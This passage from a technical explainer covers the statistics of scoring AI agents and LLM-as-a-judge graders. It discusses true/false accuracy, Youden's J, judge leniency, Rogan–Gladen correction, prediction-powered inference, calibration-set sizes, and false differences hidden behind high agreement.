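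Answering "undetermined" can also inflate a score. An agent that correctly settles 40% of its cases and declines the rest has 100% accuracy on the cases it answers. Evaluators should report the shares of right, wrong and "undetermined" answers separately for true and false hypotheses, counting "undetermined" answers in the total. They can then subtract the wrong share from the right share for each kind of hypothesis and average the two results. The agent scores 0.4 on this measure whether it declines the other 60%, tosses a coin for each or answers True to all of them, provided it settles true and false hypotheses equally often.

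### A specimen results table

The table below reports results for an invented agent that had to answer True or False. It judged 200 true hypotheses and a matching false version of each, in separate episodes. Its developers expect 90% of the hypotheses it judges in actual use to be true. The no-evidence row comes from 100 further episodes in which the agent received only irrelevant material. A case counts as undecided if the agent's log contains no decisive test.

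| Measure | Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-case accuracy | 94.0% | 188 of 200 | 90% to 97% |
| False-case accuracy | 70.0% | 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |
| Youden's J | 0.64 | | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Both twins right | 65.5% | 131 of 200 pairs | 59% to 72% |
| True to both twins | 28.5% | 57 of 200 pairs | 23% to 35% |
| False to both twins | 4.5% | 9 of 200 pairs | 2% to 8% |
| Base rate in the test | 50% | 200 of 400 | |
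| Accuracy in the test | 82.0% | 328 of 400 | 78% to 85% |
| Always-True baseline in the test | 50% | 200 of 400 | |
| Base rate expected in use | 90% | | |
| Expected accuracy in use | 91.6% | | 89% to 95% |
| Always-True baseline in use | 90% | | |
| True answers with no evidence | 83% | 83 of 100 | 74% to 89% |
| Undecided cases | 33% | 132 of 400 | 29% to 38% |
| True answers in undecided cases, hypothesis true | 84% | 54 of 64 | 74% to 91% |
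| True answers in undecided cases, hypothesis false | 84% | 57 of 68 | 73% to 91% |

The agent accepted 60 false hypotheses, and 57 of those were undecided cases. It answered True in 84% of undecided cases whether or not the hypothesis was true, so answering True by default explains most of its errors on false hypotheses. Its expected accuracy in use is 1.6 points above the always-True baseline, and the interval includes the baseline. The agent would still reject about 70% of false hypotheses, while always answering True would reject none.

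## What happens when a checker that favours True grades other systems

Developers often use one language model to judge the outputs of another. For each output, the judge checks the hypothesis "this output is valid", so valid outputs are true cases and invalid outputs are false cases. The other system's score is the share of its outputs that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts any output it can't fault, this default raises the score of any system that makes many mistakes.

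### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items. They called an item invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there. About 7.5% of the items were invalid.

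Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with accuracies of 96% and 25% would score about 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% = 90.7% overall. Accepting everything would score 92.5%, the share of items that were valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. On the same mix of items, its overall accuracy is about 81.5%, nine points below that of the judge that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones. But Gemini's Youden's J is higher, 0.37 compared with 0.21, so its verdicts are more informative.

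Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias". It is consistent with accepting by default, but some of the invalid feedback must also have been hard to fault, since all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of it. Whatever the cause, the bias affects the scores a judge awards only through the judge's two accuracies.

### From the true pass rate to the measured one

A judge accepts two kinds of output: valid ones that it recognizes and invalid ones that it misses. As with the rule violations that Collot and colleagues' judges flagged, the measured rate therefore rises in a straight line with the true one, and the slope is J:

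measured pass rate = false-alarm rate + J × true pass rate

For the 96%/25% judge, the false-alarm rate is 75% and J is 0.21:

| True pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

A system that gets everything wrong still scores 75%. Raising a system's true pass rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of invalid outputs but raises the measured pass rate by only 2.1 points.

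Such a small change is also hard to distinguish from chance. With this judge, the developer would need about 2,400 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 200 from each with a perfect judge.

The judge overrates systems when fewer than about 95% (0.75/0.79) of their outputs are valid. At that threshold, the measured and true rates are equal. Above it, the judge rejects more valid outputs than it accepts invalid ones, so it scores the best systems slightly too low.

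### Inverting the line

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. It solves the equation above for the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (measured pass rate − false-alarm rate)/J

For a measured rate of 91.8%, this gives (0.918 − 0.75)/0.21 = 0.80, which recovers the true 80%.

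Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies errors. If the measured rate were off by one point, at 92.8%, the corrected rate would be off by nearly five, at 84.8%. Errors of that size are common, because the standard error of the measured rate is 0.9 points even with 1,000 outputs. If J is zero, as it is for a judge that accepts everything, the correction is impossible.

The judge's two accuracies also have to come from somewhere. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labeled. Their confidence interval allows for chance errors in this set as well as in the measured rate. Before small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is

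[m(1 − m)/n + t²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/n₀]/J²

Here m is the rate measured from n outputs, t is the corrected rate, a is the accuracy on true cases, and f is the false-alarm rate. The calibration set contains n₁ valid and n₀ invalid outputs.

Suppose the true pass rate is 80% and people label 200 outputs at random, 160 of them valid and 40 invalid. Even if the judge then grades an unlimited number of further outputs, the calibration set leaves these margins of error:

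| Method | J | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 96% and 25% accuracy | 0.21 | ±17.2 points |
| Judge with 90% and 70% accuracy | 0.60 | ±7.8 points |
| Judge with 95% and 95% accuracy | 0.90 | ±3.4 points |
| No judge, only the 200 human labels | | ±5.5 points |

With the 96%/25% judge, the developer would get a margin about a third as wide by ignoring the judge and using the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on valid and invalid outputs is worth using only if that accuracy is at least 85%, and the minimum is higher if the true pass rate is far from 50%.

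Seven judges were placed on this scale using data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Unlike direct labels, a calibration set can be reused for later systems. This saves a lot of work (Jain and colleagues needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback from five models), but only if the judge's accuracies stay the same.

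### How many valid and invalid items to label

In the example, a one-point error in the estimated true-case accuracy moves the corrected pass rate by 3.8 points, while a one-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate moves it by only about one point, because 80% of the outputs are valid. The calibration set therefore does not need to consist mostly of invalid outputs, even though the 96%/25% judge makes most of its mistakes on them.

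Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten valid and ten invalid items. They use it to estimate the two accuracies and then divide the remaining labels in roughly this ratio:

invalid ÷ valid = (1/m − 1) × √[(1 − false-case accuracy)/(1 − true-case accuracy)]

In the example, the rule splits 200 items into 56 invalid and 144 valid. It assumes that both accuracies are close to 100%, which is far from true here. Minimizing the standard error directly gives 71 invalid and 129 valid. The choice matters little for this judge, since the margin of error is about ±16 points with either split and ±17 with 100 of each.

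Getting a chosen split of valid and invalid outputs can require many labels when invalid outputs are rare. If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, finding 71 invalid ones takes about 950 labels. Labeling only the outputs the judge rejected would find them faster, but would make the judge look as if it caught every invalid output.

### When the calibration set comes from another system

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels. In its basic form, it takes the measured pass rate and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the calibration set. It doesn't divide by J, which would magnify errors, but it assumes the judge overrates the new system by as much as it overrated the old one.

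Suppose the 96%/25% judge grades a new system with a true pass rate of 80%, and that the calibration labels are free of chance errors:

| Calibration set | Human rate minus judge's rate | PPI estimate | Rogan–Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system, 80% valid | 80.0 − 91.8 = −11.8 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Older system, 92.5% valid | 92.5 − 94.4 = −1.9 | 89.9% | 80.0% |

The older system made fewer mistakes, so the judge had fewer chances to overlook one. PPI therefore subtracts too little from the new system's score.

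Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by holding the true pass rate of the new outputs at 50% and varying that of the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. For the judge in their other simulations, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, the formulas imply PPI estimates from 40% to 60%.

PPI is the better choice when there is no such shift. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI then has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested both methods on human choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using 10% of the choices for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen,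 35 to 44 with basic PPI, and 27 to 30 with a version of PPI that gives less weight to a poor judge.

Even the narrowest of these intervals shows little benefit from the judge. Each calibration set had 41 to 49 human labels, and the standard formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from those labels alone. If an evaluator can label a random sample of the new system's outputs, PPI makes better use of the labels. Rogan–Gladen is for evaluators who have to reuse labels from an older system with a different pass rate.

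### Votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several ways of getting more accurate pass rates from their 14 judges. They compared the results with human labels for six systems, whose true pass rates ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after data repair | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four of the 14 judges, after data repair | 2.8 points |
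| Regression on human labels from five systems | 1.2 points (average over the held-out systems) |

The two largest errors were underestimates, so they did not come from leniency. The worst single judge gave Qwen Coder Plus a pass rate of 75.2% when the true rate was 92.8%. The majority vote's 14.8-point error must also have been an underestimate, because even a 100% score would have overrated the weakest system by only 13.5 points. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges returned them in the wrong format. The vote counted an item as invalid unless at least eight judges called it valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as an "invalid" one. Matching up misformatted verdicts reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

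The veto treats an item as valid unless at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, and missing verdicts don't count against it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid items, so letting any one judge veto an item could have rejected up to 42% of them.

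With a false-alarm rate of 69.1% and a J of 0.264, the veto's errors cancel at a true pass rate of about 94%, close to the rates of most of the six systems. For a system with a true pass rate of 60%, the measured pass rate would be 85%. Jain and colleagues also chose the four-vote threshold using the human labels, so the 2.8-point figure partly reflects tuning to these systems.

Their regression applies the linear relation between true and measured pass rates to every pair of judge and system. From the 196 measured pass rates that 14 judges gave 14 systems, it estimates 42 numbers, which are the 14 true pass rates and two accuracies per judge. It keeps these estimates close to the values known from human labels. Without any human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels from one system, it matched the best voting method, and with labels from five, its largest error fell to 1.2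 points.

That last figure, 1.2 points, is an average of six errors, one per system, because calibrating on five of the six systems leaves only one to test. The other figures in the table are each the worst of many errors, so they aren't comparable with it. A baseline that uses no judge and predicts each system's pass rate as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average and 7.0 at worst. The regression does better, but a test on systems with a wider range of pass rates would be more convincing.

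### If the judge's accuracies change

The regression and the Rogan–Gladen correction both assume that a judge's two accuracies are the same for every system it grades. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this assumption "confusion-matrix stability". It proposes a different correction and applies it only after checking a similar assumption.

The assumption could fail if a new system makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose its true pass rate is still 80%, but the 96%/25% judge now accepts 85% of its invalid outputs instead of 75%. The measured rate rises from 91.8% to 93.8%. Correcting it with the old accuracies gives 89.5%, so the developer sees a false improvement of 9.5 points, compared with 2 points in the uncorrected scores.

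Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a checker's accuracies vary between the systems it grades. GPT-4's feedback had a true pass rate of 86.5%. With the veto's average accuracies, the line gives a measured rate of 91.9%, which is 5.4 points too high. But the veto was never off by more than 2.8 points on any of the six systems, so it must have been stricter with GPT-4's feedback than with the rest.

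Chen and colleagues' calibration sets suggest the same thing. When people had not preferred Claude, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74% of the time if the other chatbot was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% if it was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% if it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only a few dozen labels, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The accuracies can also change when the same models receive different prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then used an automatic scorer to flag answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its rate of wrong flags ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, the differences were not statistically significant.

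Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. The increase was 2.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, when a separate language model was used as the reference. No person checked the reference labels, so they could be wrong too.

Correcting each prompt's rate separately didn't solve the problem. For another pair of prompts, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton therefore recommends labeling the same cases under both conditions and checking the difference directly. A developer comparing two systems can do the same by having people label both systems' outputs for the same tasks.

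### High agreement can hide a false difference

Raw agreement with human raters is a weak test of a judge, though researchers often use it to justify one. Among the 21 judges in Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), *Reliability without Validity*, about 85% agreement with people's choices between two answers corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48.

Even when a judge has a high kappa, comparisons based on its scores can be misleading. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which the groups being compared did not really differ, and counted how often a test on the judge's scores found a significant difference. This false positive rate, which is different from the rate at which a judge accepts invalid outputs, should have been 5%. For valid/invalid verdicts, it was about 37% in one case where kappa was 0.81. Higher kappa reduced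 the risk for such verdicts, but for ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two systems each have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge accepts 95% of the valid outputs from both. It also accepts 5% of one system's invalid outputs and 15% of the other's. Its kappa over all the outputs is 0.85, but it gives the systems pass rates of 50% and 55%. With 1,000 outputs from each system, a standard test would find a significant difference about 61% of the time. With 4,000 from each, it would do so almost every time, because more data makes the difference caused by the judge's bias easier to detect.

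Arawjo also found a false difference with real judges. Six language models rated 860 student essays on four topics, and their average ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings of 30 essays per topic. The judges' ratings differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores that trained raters had given all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

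The PPI-corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated this test with 300 different random samples of human-rated essays, it found a significant difference 5% of the time.
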